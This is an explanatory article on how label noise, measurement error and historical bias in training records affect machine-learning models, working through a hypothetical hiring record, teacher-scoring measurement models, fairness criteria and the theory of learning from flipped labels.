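# Noise and historical bias in machine learning from data

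## How models are fitted to data, and what noise and bias mean

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule, called a model, from recorded examples instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Lenders use models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, and firms use them to sort job applications. A model's quality depends on the records, and records about people contain recording mistakes, gaps, skewed judgments and the results of past unequal treatment. Researchers call these faults "noise" or "bias", but both words have several meanings, and a remedy for one kind of noise or bias can be useless against another.

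The most common way to fit a model is supervised learning, which starts from a table of past cases. Each case has features, the recorded properties that the model uses as input, and a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. For a lender, the features might be income, occupation and debt history, and the label might be whether the person repaid. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the steps for a lender with 1,000 past cases. The developers set aside 300 cases for a final test and 100 for comparing candidate models, and fit each candidate on the remaining 600.

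Fitting means searching a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average error on those 600 cases. A loss function measures the error on each case; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since a flexible model could memorise the 600 answers, the developers report its error on the 300 held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting. But the held-out cases come from the same records, so if the lender's clerks made the same mistake throughout, the test cases contain it too and the test will not reveal it.

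*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the best possible rule for a given set of features under the simple loss. This rule, the Bayes-optimal classifier, predicts "yes" for a person with features x if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 1/2, where Y is whatever the developers put in the label column. That is, it predicts "yes" if more than half of all people with those features have a positive outcome. Developers usually can't compute this rule because most combinations of features appear rarely or never in a finite sample, so training only approximates it.

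A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes its labels from the text itself. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody marks the passages as true or fair. In post-training, the later stages, developers shape the model's behaviour, for instance with example answers and people's ratings of its output. The model represents each word or passage as a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

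### A hiring record

A hypothetical firm has 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and wants a model to sort new applications by whether the applicant can do the job. This ability is a construct, which means that nobody observes it directly. The firm does have its managers' past decisions, so it uses "hired" as the label. (It could use later job performance instead, but then it would have labels only for the people it hired, a problem researchers call selective labels.) In truth, 50 of the 100 applicants in each group were able to do the job, and the managers decided as follows.

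| Group | Able, hired | Able, rejected | Not able, hired | Not able, rejected | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

The managers were wrong about 20 people in each group. In group A their mistakes went both ways and cancelled out in the total. In group B every mistake went against an able applicant.

The firm sees only who was hired. Its totals of 50 and 30 would be the same if the managers had made no mistakes and only 30 of the B applicants were able. The example assumes that the groups are equally able. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls this assumption "we're all equal" and contrasts it with "what you see is what you get", the assumption that the recorded data closely match the qualities the decision maker cares about. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the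 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the same problem in a toy hiring model where one group has lower performance ratings. The cause might be prejudiced managers, an unwelcoming workplace, unequal schooling, a real difference between the groups or some mixture, and it can't be determined from the ratings alone. So anyone who calls a record biased or unbiased is relying on evidence or assumptions from outside the record.

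### Noise

In its simplest sense, noise is random error in a recorded value, such as when a clerk ticks the wrong box. Errors in labels are called label noise, which researchers classify by what the chance of an error depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the usual names. Noise is "completely at random" if every label has the same chance of being wrong, "at random" if the chance depends only on the true answer, and "not at random" if it also depends on the features of the case. Occasional slips by crowd workers paid to label examples are completely at random and probably easy to fix, while errors on examples that are hard for any human are not at random and seem harder to fix. The names come from the statistics of missing data, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that the three-way split is not universally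 accepted. In the hiring record, the managers misjudged a fifth of the able A applicants and a fifth of the others, which is what completely random noise would look like. Their errors about group B affected only able applicants, so they were not random.

A record can be free of error and still contain outcomes that no rule predicts. Suppose 20 applicants have the same grades and the same interview score, and 14 of them would do well in the job. The best rule on those two features predicts success for all 20 and is wrong about 6. Statisticians call this leftover variation noise too. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define it as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome among cases with identical features, and show that its size depends on what has gone into the table. A die roll is pure chance to someone who knows nothing about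 the throw, and fully predictable to someone who has measured every relevant physical quantity. If Z stands for an unrecorded feature, then

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x))²].

The first term on the right is the variation that would remain if the firm recorded Z, and the second is the variation that Z would explain. Let Z be a good reference from a former employer. Ten of the 20 applicants have one, and all ten would do well; 4 of the other ten would. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the variance without Z is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With Z, it is 0 for the first ten and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the rest, which averages 0.12, so the reference explains the remaining 0.09. The best rule is now wrong about 4 people instead of 6. But for the ten without a reference, the uncertainty is 0.24, higher than the 0.21 the firm had supposed. Gruber and colleagues stress that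 leaving out a feature can make a model's uncertainty too low for some cases even where it is too high on average.

Psychologists use "noise" to mean inconsistency in human judgment. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. His co-author Olivier Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data on one company. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent. The same person can also judge the same case differently on two occasions. Sibony says that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects actual performance. He attributes the rest to noise, because some raters are more generous than others, moods change, and each rater reacts to each employee in their own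 way.

A manager's dislike of B applicants is noise only if other managers lean the other way. If most managers share it, it shifts the average and becomes bias. When a firm trains a model on judges' decisions, their inconsistency becomes label noise, which is hard to detect afterwards. Kahneman points out in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise is visible only in the statistics of many judgments. A hiring record usually holds one decision per applicant, so it doesn't directly show how much two managers would have disagreed about the same person.

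### Bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error in an estimate: the estimate differs from the true value on average, and not merely now and then. *Introduction* gives the example of a retailer whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. For a model that predicts a number, the expected squared error at given features x splits into three parts, which Gruber and colleagues write as

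E[(Y − ŷ)²] = Var(Y | x) + Var(ŷ | x) + bias(ŷ | x)².

Here ŷ is the model's prediction. Var(Y | x) is again the variation that the features leave unexplained, and no choice of model changes it. Var(ŷ | x) measures how much the prediction would change if the developers drew a new training sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true average of Y. A more flexible model usually has less bias but more variance. Social groups do not appear in this equation. If Y is "hired", a model with zero statistical bias reproduces the managers' average decision for each combination of features, including any effect of how they treated group B.

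Label bias is a fault in Y itself. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines it as a systematic mismatch between the construct of interest, Y*, and the observed label, Ỹ, where the relationship between the two differs across groups. The paper describes several ways it arises. Developers may use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, such as health spending in place of health need. An instrument may also work less well for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen in Black patients at roughly three times the rate for white patients. Finally, the people who supply the labels may disfavour a group, as the firm's managers did.

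Li and colleagues also give a formula, under which label bias exists if P(Y* = Ỹ) differs between groups. The formula is narrower than their wording. In the hiring record, the label matches true ability for 80 of 100 people in both groups, so by the formula there is no label bias, even though the managers turned away twice as many able applicants from B as from A and hired no unable ones from B. Detecting this bias requires counting wrongful rejections and wrongful hires separately, which, as Li and colleagues note, cannot be done from the data alone because Y* is not in the data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use "label bias" more broadly, for any case in which the outcome of interest is observed only with measurement error, such as arrests recorded in place of offences, whether or not the error differs between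 groups.

Historical bias can occur without any recording error. In Suresh and Guttag's definition, it "arises even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", whenever present or past conditions in society lead to a model that does harm. The hiring example would show this if the managers had judged everyone correctly, but only 30 of the B applicants were able because the local college had for years refused to admit members of B. The firm's totals would again be 50 and 30, and every label would be right, but a model trained on them would still carry the college's exclusion forward. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, in which "nurse" lies close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men because the texts use them that way. *Introduction* explains that training does not filter out such patterns because a learning algorithm has no general way to tell knowledge, such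 as the link between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink. That distinction rests on social norms and moral judgments.

Suresh and Guttag list historical bias as one of seven sources of harm. Representation bias means the sample has too few people of some kind. Measurement bias comes from poor or uneven choices of features and labels, and includes label bias. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups that need different ones, and learning bias comes from a training objective that widens gaps between groups. Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not resemble the people the system will be used on, and deployment bias arises when an institution uses the system for something other than its intended purpose.

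They motivate the list with two imagined colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding records of more women improves the model. The other trains a model on human ratings of résumés to rate job applicants, and finds that it rates women lower. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes because the new examples come with the same kind of ratings.

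### Rates and scores

The base rate is the share of a group with a positive outcome. In the hiring example, the base rate for ability is 50 of 100 in both groups. For the label "hired", it is 50 of 100 in group A and 30 of 100 in group B.

Demographic parity requires accepting each group at the same rate. The managers accepted 50% of A and 30% of B, so their decisions violate it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a firm could meet this requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that even a perfect predictor violates the requirement when base rates differ between groups.

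They propose two conditions that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people with a positive true outcome are accepted at the same rate in each group. The managers' decisions fail this condition, since they hired 40 of the 50 able A applicants (80%) and 30 of the 50 able B applicants (60%). Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are the rates at which people with a negative true outcome are accepted. The managers hired 10 of the 50 such applicants in A and none of the 50 in B. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions, but an imperfect one often does not. According to *Classification*, even the optimal predictor generally has different error rates in groups whose base rates differ.

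Many models give a score instead of a yes or no. The AUC is a common measure of how good these scores are, and it is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two able applicants score 8 and 5, and two who are not able score 6 and 3. The able applicant scores higher in three of the four pairs (8 over 6, 8 over 3 and 5 over 3), so the AUC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

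All of these measures except demographic parity refer to a true outcome, but in practice developers use the recorded label instead. Suppose a model copies the firm's managers exactly. Measured against the label "hired", it accepts every positive case and no negative case in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds and has an AUC of 100%. Measured against ability, it accepts 80% of the able people in A and 60% of those in B. *Classification* acknowledges that equal error rates are meaningless when the target is inadequate. It adds that the same is true of supervised learning in general, and that it may be better not to use supervised learning where people cannot agree on an adequate target.

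## The argument that machine learning is modelling from noisy data

Critics of machine learning often say that a model trained on records about people is only a model of the records. The argument behind this claim has five steps.

1. Data are measurements, which institutions usually made for purposes of their own.
2. The construct that a model's users want to know about is usually not in the data.
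3. Training picks the rule that agrees best with the data.
4. A good score therefore shows that the model agrees with the data.
5. A claim that the model tracks the construct needs a further argument, which links the data to the construct.

"Noisy" here describes any difference, random or systematic, between the recorded data and the construct they are meant to measure. Different writers have supplied the steps of the argument, which has no single founding text.

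Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, uses crime to illustrate the first two. Nobody has a measure of crime, only records of arrests, reports and imprisonment, none of which corresponds one to one with the crimes people commit. Medical records have similar limits. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* points out that some contain the doctor's perception of a patient's state, and that hospitals differ in how they collect and label data. Developers may see little of this because, as Andrews (2024) notes in *The Immortal Science of ML*, they often receive large datasets after other people have decided what the entries stand for.

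Malik claims that what is measurable in social systems is almost never what is of interest. That is too strong for some uses, since a shop forecasting next week's sales wants the number its tills will record. But creditworthiness, illness and friendship are constructs, and the data contain only stand-ins for them, such as loan repayments, medical bills and links on a social network.

For the third step, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) write in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that training measures a model's error against answers that are correct "according to the information included in the training sample". The procedure refers to nothing outside that sample, so a low loss can show at most that the model agrees with it. Malik gives the case of untrained annotators who label examples by their own rules of thumb. Their labels may be meaningless, in which case a model that reproduces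 them with high accuracy is meaningless too.

The conclusion is modest. A model may well be right about the construct, but its score doesn't establish this.

### Measurement models

Social scientists have methods for building the missing link, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, propose that machine learning adopt them. The central tool is a measurement model, a statistical model that connects an unobserved construct to things people can observe. One of their examples is EVAAS, a system that scores teachers across the United States. The construct is a teacher's effectiveness, and the observations are pupils' results in standardised tests. In simplified form, the model of one pupil's result is

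result = μ + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + ε.

Here μ is the average result in the state or district for that subject, grade and year. Each τ is the effect of one of the pupil's current or earlier teachers, and each w is that teacher's share of the teaching time. The last term, ε, is test error, which the developers assume averages zero. Suppose the average is 60 and two teachers share a pupil equally, one with an effect of +6 and the other with −2. The expected result is 60 + 3 − 1 = 62, and if the pupil gets 65, the other 3 points count as test error. A teacher's score combines the estimated effects on all of their pupils.

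The equation has no term for a private tutor or a long illness, so fitting it attributes their effects to the teachers or to error. The equation also assumes that being effective means raising test results. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state such assumptions and test them before anyone uses the scores, and they describe two properties to test for.

Construct reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs, so measurements at different times should agree if the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach take a counterexample from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model of the same general type as EVAAS. It is hard to believe that his teaching changed that much.

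Construct validity means scores are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to low variance and validity to the absence of statistical bias, and divide validity into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the teacher scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
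| Content | Does the model include what belongs to effectiveness and nothing else, and combine the parts correctly? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of effectiveness that have already passed such tests? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores follow something else, such as the wealth of the pupils' families? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that the model did not use, such as how many pupils finish school? |
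| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out well-founded claims about effective teachers? |
| Consequential | What happens to teachers and pupils when districts act on the scores? |

Another of O'Neil's cases is evidence against the convergent validity of teacher scores. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Two teachers' cases can't show how often such scores are wrong, but they illustrate how to check whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between measures is weak evidence of validity if the measures share a flaw. For example, two risk scores that both use arrests in place of crimes will tend to agree. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree.

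These checks all differ from the usual test on held-out cases. Jacobs and Wallach explicitly distinguish even predictive validity from that test. The held-out test measures whether the model predicts the same label for new cases, while predictive validity concerns facts outside the model. A teacher-scoring system could forecast next year's test results very accurately and still be a poor guide to who teaches well.

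### Construct space and observed space

Friedler and colleagues describe the same gap geometrically. In their construct space, each person's position depends on the qualities the decision maker wants to judge, and the distance between two people shows how much they really differ for the task. In the observed space, each person's position depends on their recorded features. A college may want applicants with grit, the ability to persevere towards a goal, but have only a questionnaire score. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) presents the scheme with the same split for outcomes, where creditworthiness is a construct and loan default is its observed stand-in.

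Moving from one space to the other can change the distances between people. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when the move distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. Suppose an admissions test scores every applicant from group B 50 points too low. Comparisons within each group remain right, so looking at either group alone would not reveal the error, but every comparison between an A applicant and a B applicant is off by 50 points.

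The paper then proves what a decision maker can guarantee under each of its two opposed assumptions. If the observed space closely matches the construct space ("what you see is what you get"), a college that treats people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. This guarantee holds only for graded decisions, because any yes-or-no cutoff separates some people who are nearly equal. If all groups are alike in the construct space ("we're all equal"), giving each group the same spread of decisions avoids discrimination. But if the groups differ, the same policy discriminates against the group that performs better. Under either assumption, the decision maker is assuming the fifth step.

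### Do errors average out?

Errors cancel in large datasets only if they average zero, which limits the common reply that more data removes noise. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with repeated measurements of one person's height. Each measurement is h + ε, the true height plus an error. If the errors average zero, as they might with a good ruler and an unsteady hand, the mean of many measurements approaches h. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with heights on dating websites, which both sexes overstate, men more often and by more. If men add 3 centimetres on average, the mean height in a million male profiles is 3 centimetres too high, and adding more profiles doesn't correct it.

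Malik describes an error of this kind in Google Ngrams, which charts how often words appear in scanned books. The scanning software read an old printed form of the letter "s" as "f" in books spanning more than a century. The collection also contains only one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts as much as a book that few people bought, which makes word frequencies a poor measure of what people were reading.

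Averaging also depends on having many similar cases, and a minority by definition supplies fewer. In *How big data is unfair*, a 2014 essay, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt imagines a model that sorts real from fake user names with an error rate of 5%. If one name in ten is ethnic, that rate could come from unavoidable errors spread evenly across all names, or from a model that is right about every common name and wrong about half of the ethnic ones. Hardt says there is no principled method for telling noise from such a modelling error, and that finding out takes a lot of knowledge of the field.

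### Accurate records of real differences

Hardt also argues that if training data reflect social bias against a minority, the algorithm is likely to incorporate it. He adds that deleting the column for race doesn't help, because other features reveal race. Stucchio (2016), in *let that be your last battlefield*, attacks similar claims made by O'Neil and in the press. He argues that a disparity may be real, and that a model can even correct biased inputs.

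To show this, he simulated 1,000 students, about a quarter of them black, and predicted their college grades from two test scores and their race. He used linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of the features. In one simulated world, black students score half a point lower on both tests and do as well in college as those scores predict. The regression gives race a weight near zero and predicts lower average grades for black students, which is correct in that world.

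In another world, the two tests are unfair. Each takes half a point off black students' scores, while college grades depend only on ability, which does not differ by race. The regression gives each test a weight of about one third, so the two deductions lower a black student's predicted grade by about 0.33. It also gives race a weight of +0.32, which cancels nearly all of this. When Stucchio removes the race column, the regression can no longer make this correction.

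The correction works because the college grades in the simulation are free of bias. If the professors had also marked black students down by 0.33, the weight on race would have come out near zero. By Stucchio's rule, a zero weight means the tests are unbiased, so the unfair tests would have passed. He concedes that regression also can't distinguish tests that are biased against a group from a group that really does better than its scores suggest. He cites research on real students in which tests and school exams, judged by college grades, favoured black students and slightly disadvantaged Asian ones. That result, too, holds only if college grades are a fair measure of what the college cares about.

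Stucchio's reply corrects the frequent mistake of treating a disparity in a model's output as proof that the record contains errors, but a link between the label and the construct is still needed.

### Learning without theory

Another reply is that learning from data removes the need for theory, including any account of what the data measure. Andrews calls this hope the theory-free ideal and finds it among scientists as well as journalists. A joint report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute describes the standard method as a search for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". Andrews objects that people rely on theory before any learning starts. Anyone who measures something has already decided that it exists, whether it comes in categories or amounts, how often to sample it and what to leave out.

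Andrews compares two uses of machine learning in biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, incorporates a lot of biological knowledge. Its developers supplied it with related protein sequences, because parts of a protein that vary together may touch when it folds, and they wrote the geometry of chemical bonds into the loss function. In studies of gene activity in single cells, by contrast, researchers routinely compress measurements with up to hundreds of thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional picture and interpret the clusters they see. Andrews reports a 2021 analysis by Chari and Pachter, who found that this distorts the data badly. When they forced the same data into arbitrary shapes, including an elephant, the result preserved the relevant structure at least as well as the standard pictures did.

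Termine and colleagues take a position in between. They argue that people can build a model with fairly little theory of the field, but need that theory to use or interpret it. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine the five-step argument, which doesn't depend on how much theory the fitting requires. People need theory once they take the model's output to be about illness or ability.

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* argues that acting on a model's output is enough to commit people to a theory. Its example is a medical system that attributes a woman's nausea, tight chest and jaw pain to anxiety, although these symptoms are typical of heart attacks in women. If doctors send her home with a sedative, they have acted on the theory that a psychiatric condition caused her symptoms.

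### Is there one correct description?

The word "noise" suggests that there is a clean signal underneath. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, argues that talk of fixing a biased dataset assumes a single correct description of reality, and that the description taken as correct is often just the status quo. Ideas of fairness change over time and differ between societies, so she wants definitions of bias to stay open to revision. She says she is not calling for relativism, only rejecting final answers. She also thinks the slogan "bias in, bias out" reduces deep social injustices to a defect in datasets. People could still use a supposedly bias-free tool to punish or surveil, she adds.

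This objection applies more to some constructs than to others. There is one right answer to whether a clerk copied a date of birth correctly, but no right answer to whether an applicant has merit until someone says what merit means. Malik makes a similar point with two pictures. One shows an extinct animal that looks like a cat but belonged to a different family, and the other a real cat so well camouflaged that people may not see it. Which picture should be labelled "cat" depends on whether the label is meant to record descent or what people perceive.

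Jacobs and Wallach accept that some constructs are contested in this way. They ask developers to state which understanding of a construct they are measuring, and they regard disputes over that choice as disputes about values. The argument can accommodate Birhane's point if "error" always means error relative to a stated construct. The choice of construct then needs a separate justification, which measurement cannot provide.

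### Injustice in an accurate record

Historical bias is a harder problem for the argument because it can exist where the record contains no error. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work, so they really are less likely to repay.

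If the construct is repayment, the label can match the construct for every person. There is then no noise to average out and no wrong label to find, and "correcting" the labels would make them false. The algorithm could pass all of Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity except perhaps the last, which concerns consequences.

The five-step argument therefore gives no reason to object to this bank, because the link it requires between record and construct holds here. An objection has to rest on a premise about justice, for example that inequality is wrong in itself, or that any action which contributes to an unjust situation is wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that people can reasonably reject both premises. They conclude that regulators, ethics committees and campaigners should call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably deny that its lower accuracy for some groups makes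 unrestricted use wrong in at least one respect. They count a disagreement as reasonable if it would survive flawless reasoning from equally good evidence. Birhane instead starts with the people a system harms most, and gives their experience authority in judging whether the system is unjust.

The objection can also be restated as one about measurement by changing the construct. Friedler and colleagues mention a college that wants to admit people for their potential at birth, regardless of how schooling has affected it. For that college, an accurate record of achievement is a distorted record of potential, so historical bias becomes measurement error. Similarly, an accurate record of who can do a job today can be an inaccurate record of who could have done it with equal schooling. A college or an employer can act on the new construct by offering teaching or training. But a lender can't collect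 repayments from the income that people would have had in a fairer society, so if it adopts the new construct, someone has to bear the losses.

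## What random and systematic errors do to a fitted model

A short calculation shows what wrong labels do to a model. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on the true answer. True positives enter the record as negatives at rate a, and true negatives enter it as positives at rate b. Take a large number of people with identical features, of whom a share q are truly positive. The recorded positives among them are the true positives that kept their label, (1 − a)q, and the true negatives that flipped, b(1 − q). Together these make

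recorded share = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)q + b.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues use this formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) to work out the best rule for flipped labels. A flexible model with enough data learns the recorded share, because training compares its predictions only with the recorded labels.

If a + b is below 1, the recorded share rises with q, so people who are more likely to be positive still get higher scores. If a + b equals 1, the recorded share is b for everyone and the labels contain no information about the truth. If a + b is above 1, the order of scores reverses.

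The right cut-off usually moves. With true labels, the best rule accepts people whose q is above 1/2. The recorded share is above 1/2 only if

q > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

When a and b are equal, the right-hand side is 1/2 and the decisions don't change. With a = 0.3 and b = 0 it is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so a model fitted to the record wrongly rejects everyone whose q lies between 0.5 and 0.71. A firm that knew the flip rates could make the right decisions by accepting people with a recorded share above 0.35 instead of 0.5.

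### When only one group's labels are wrong

Suppose two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, each have a 0.6 chance of being able to do the job, and the firm hires anyone whose predicted chance is above 0.5. Group A's labels are correct, but the training data mislabels 30% of the able people in group B as not able. The model predicts 0.6 for the applicant from group A and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the applicant from group B, so the firm hires only the first.

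| True chance of being able | Learned score in A | Learned score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The model still ranks applicants within group B correctly, so a test of the ranking in that group alone would find no error. But it ranks some applicants from group B below applicants from group A who have a lower true chance. For example, an applicant from group B with a true chance of 0.7 scores 0.49, below an applicant from group A with a true chance of 0.5.

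More data narrows the spread of the model's estimates around the wrong value. If the training data include 100 applicants from group B with these features, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.32 and 0.52, so chance might still put the applicant above the cut-off. With 10,000 such applicants, the range is 0.41 to 0.43, and the model is almost certain to reject the applicant.

The managers in the earlier hiring record made the same number of mistakes in each group, but the mistakes affect the model's scores differently. This assumes that their errors depended only on group and ability. In group A, a and b were both 0.2, so the model gives an applicant with a true chance of 0.6 a score of 0.56, and people still pass if their true chance is above 1/2. In group B, a was 0.4 and b was 0, so the same applicant scores 0.36, and only people with a true chance above 0.83 pass.

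These calculations assume that the model can distinguish the groups, from a group column or from other features that reveal group membership. If it can't, and equal numbers of A and B applicants share the same features, the model in the 30% example gives them all 0.51, the average of 0.6 and 0.42. That score is too low for both groups, and an A applicant with slightly weaker features now loses a job because of errors in B's labels.

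In experiments, errors concentrated in one group do more damage than random errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that models are robust to random label noise but sensitive to label bias even at modest levels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that label bias affects fairness more than a shortage of data does. Label bias mainly lowers the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group. Even when the label bias was weak, equal opportunity improved when the researchers left that group out of the training data.

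Group-specific errors also distort checks for fairness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which group A has 200 true positives and correct labels. Group B has 300 true positives, but a quarter of its positives and a quarter of its negatives are mislabelled. The best single rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels accepts 50% of the recorded positives in both groups. Measured against the true labels, it accepts 50% of the positives in A and 67% in B. The recorded figure for B is too low because 75 of its 300 recorded positives are really negatives, whom the rule correctly rejects. The requirement also cuts accuracy in group A to 50%, although the features perfectly determine the correct label there. Whether such a requirement can undo a bias in the labels depends on how the bias arose.

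### Random errors in theory

Researchers have known since the 1980s that labels that flip at the same rate everywhere are much less harmful. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits the first formal treatment to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official searches every traveller during training, but some searches miss contraband and others find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent person's bag. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half.

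Angluin and Laird prove that the official can simply choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with the record when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens at the rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η, so every other rule disagrees more often, and the difference can be detected with enough examples. The number needed depends on η. If η is 0.2, a rule that is wrong for 10% of travellers disagrees with 26% of the labels, against 20% for the true rule. If η is 0.45, the figures are 46% and 45%. This gap is one sixth as large, and because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, detecting it takes at least 36 times as many.

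The official doesn't have to know η, since the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of it. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long. Angluin and Laird show that the search is NP-complete even for very simple rules, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. They offer an efficient method for one important class of logical rules.

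Natarajan and colleagues extended the theory to flip rates that differ between positives and negatives, and showed that weighting the two kinds of mistake differently can move the cut-off back. They also measured how much noise reduces accuracy. On an artificial dataset with two features, a standard classifier got 90.8% of test cases right after training on clean labels and 88.5% after 40% of the training labels had been flipped at random. Accuracy fell more on a real heart disease dataset with 270 records, where one of their noise-corrected methods was 83% accurate with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% accurate with 40% flipped. There may be too few records for the random errors to average out.

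### Errors that depend on the case

The guarantee fails if some cases are more error-prone than others. In a small counterexample from Angluin and Laird, all cases are truly positive, but 10% of them belong to a group whose labels are wrong 60% of the time, and the other 90% have labels that are wrong 48% of the time. The true rule, "everything is positive", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls the smaller group negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so it fits the labels better than the true rule, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The limit is far stricter when an adversary picks the errors to do the most damage. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no method can then guarantee an error rate as low as the share of corrupted examples.

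Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the flip formula still holds if a and b are different for every case. What survives then depends on the pattern of errors and on the use of the model:

- **Yes-or-no decisions at 1/2.** These stay right if, for each case, positives and negatives flip at the same rate f and f is below one half. The recorded share is then on the same side of 1/2 as the true one.
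- **Decisions at another cut-off.** These go wrong. To find people with q above t, one needs a recorded share above t + f(1 − 2t). A hospital that wants to treat everyone with a risk above 20% would need a cut-off of 26% for patients whose labels flip at a rate of 0.1, and 38% for patients with a rate of 0.3. It would have to know f for each patient.
- **Rankings.** These can go wrong too. A case with q = 0.9 and f = 0.4 has a recorded share of 0.58. A case with q = 0.7 and f = 0.05 has one of 0.68 and overtakes it.

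Menon and colleagues prove that label errors don't change the ranking if they are most common among borderline cases and become rarer towards both extremes, provided that in each case a positive label is as likely to flip as a negative one (a weaker condition also works). This pattern plausibly describes people labelling pictures, who mostly mislabel the hard ones. To imitate it, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that are easy to confuse. A simple linear model trained on these labels still got 94% of clean test digits right. The pattern poorly describes managers who reject able applicants from one group, because those errors depend on group membership and can affect the strongest candidates.

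Later theory strengthens the case for not correcting ordinary noise. *Label Noise* (2024) studies errors that vary from case to case and proves that, under its assumptions, no method can guarantee much better results than training as if the labels were correct. But if the recorded labels favour a wrong answer for some cases, even the best available method may perform badly.

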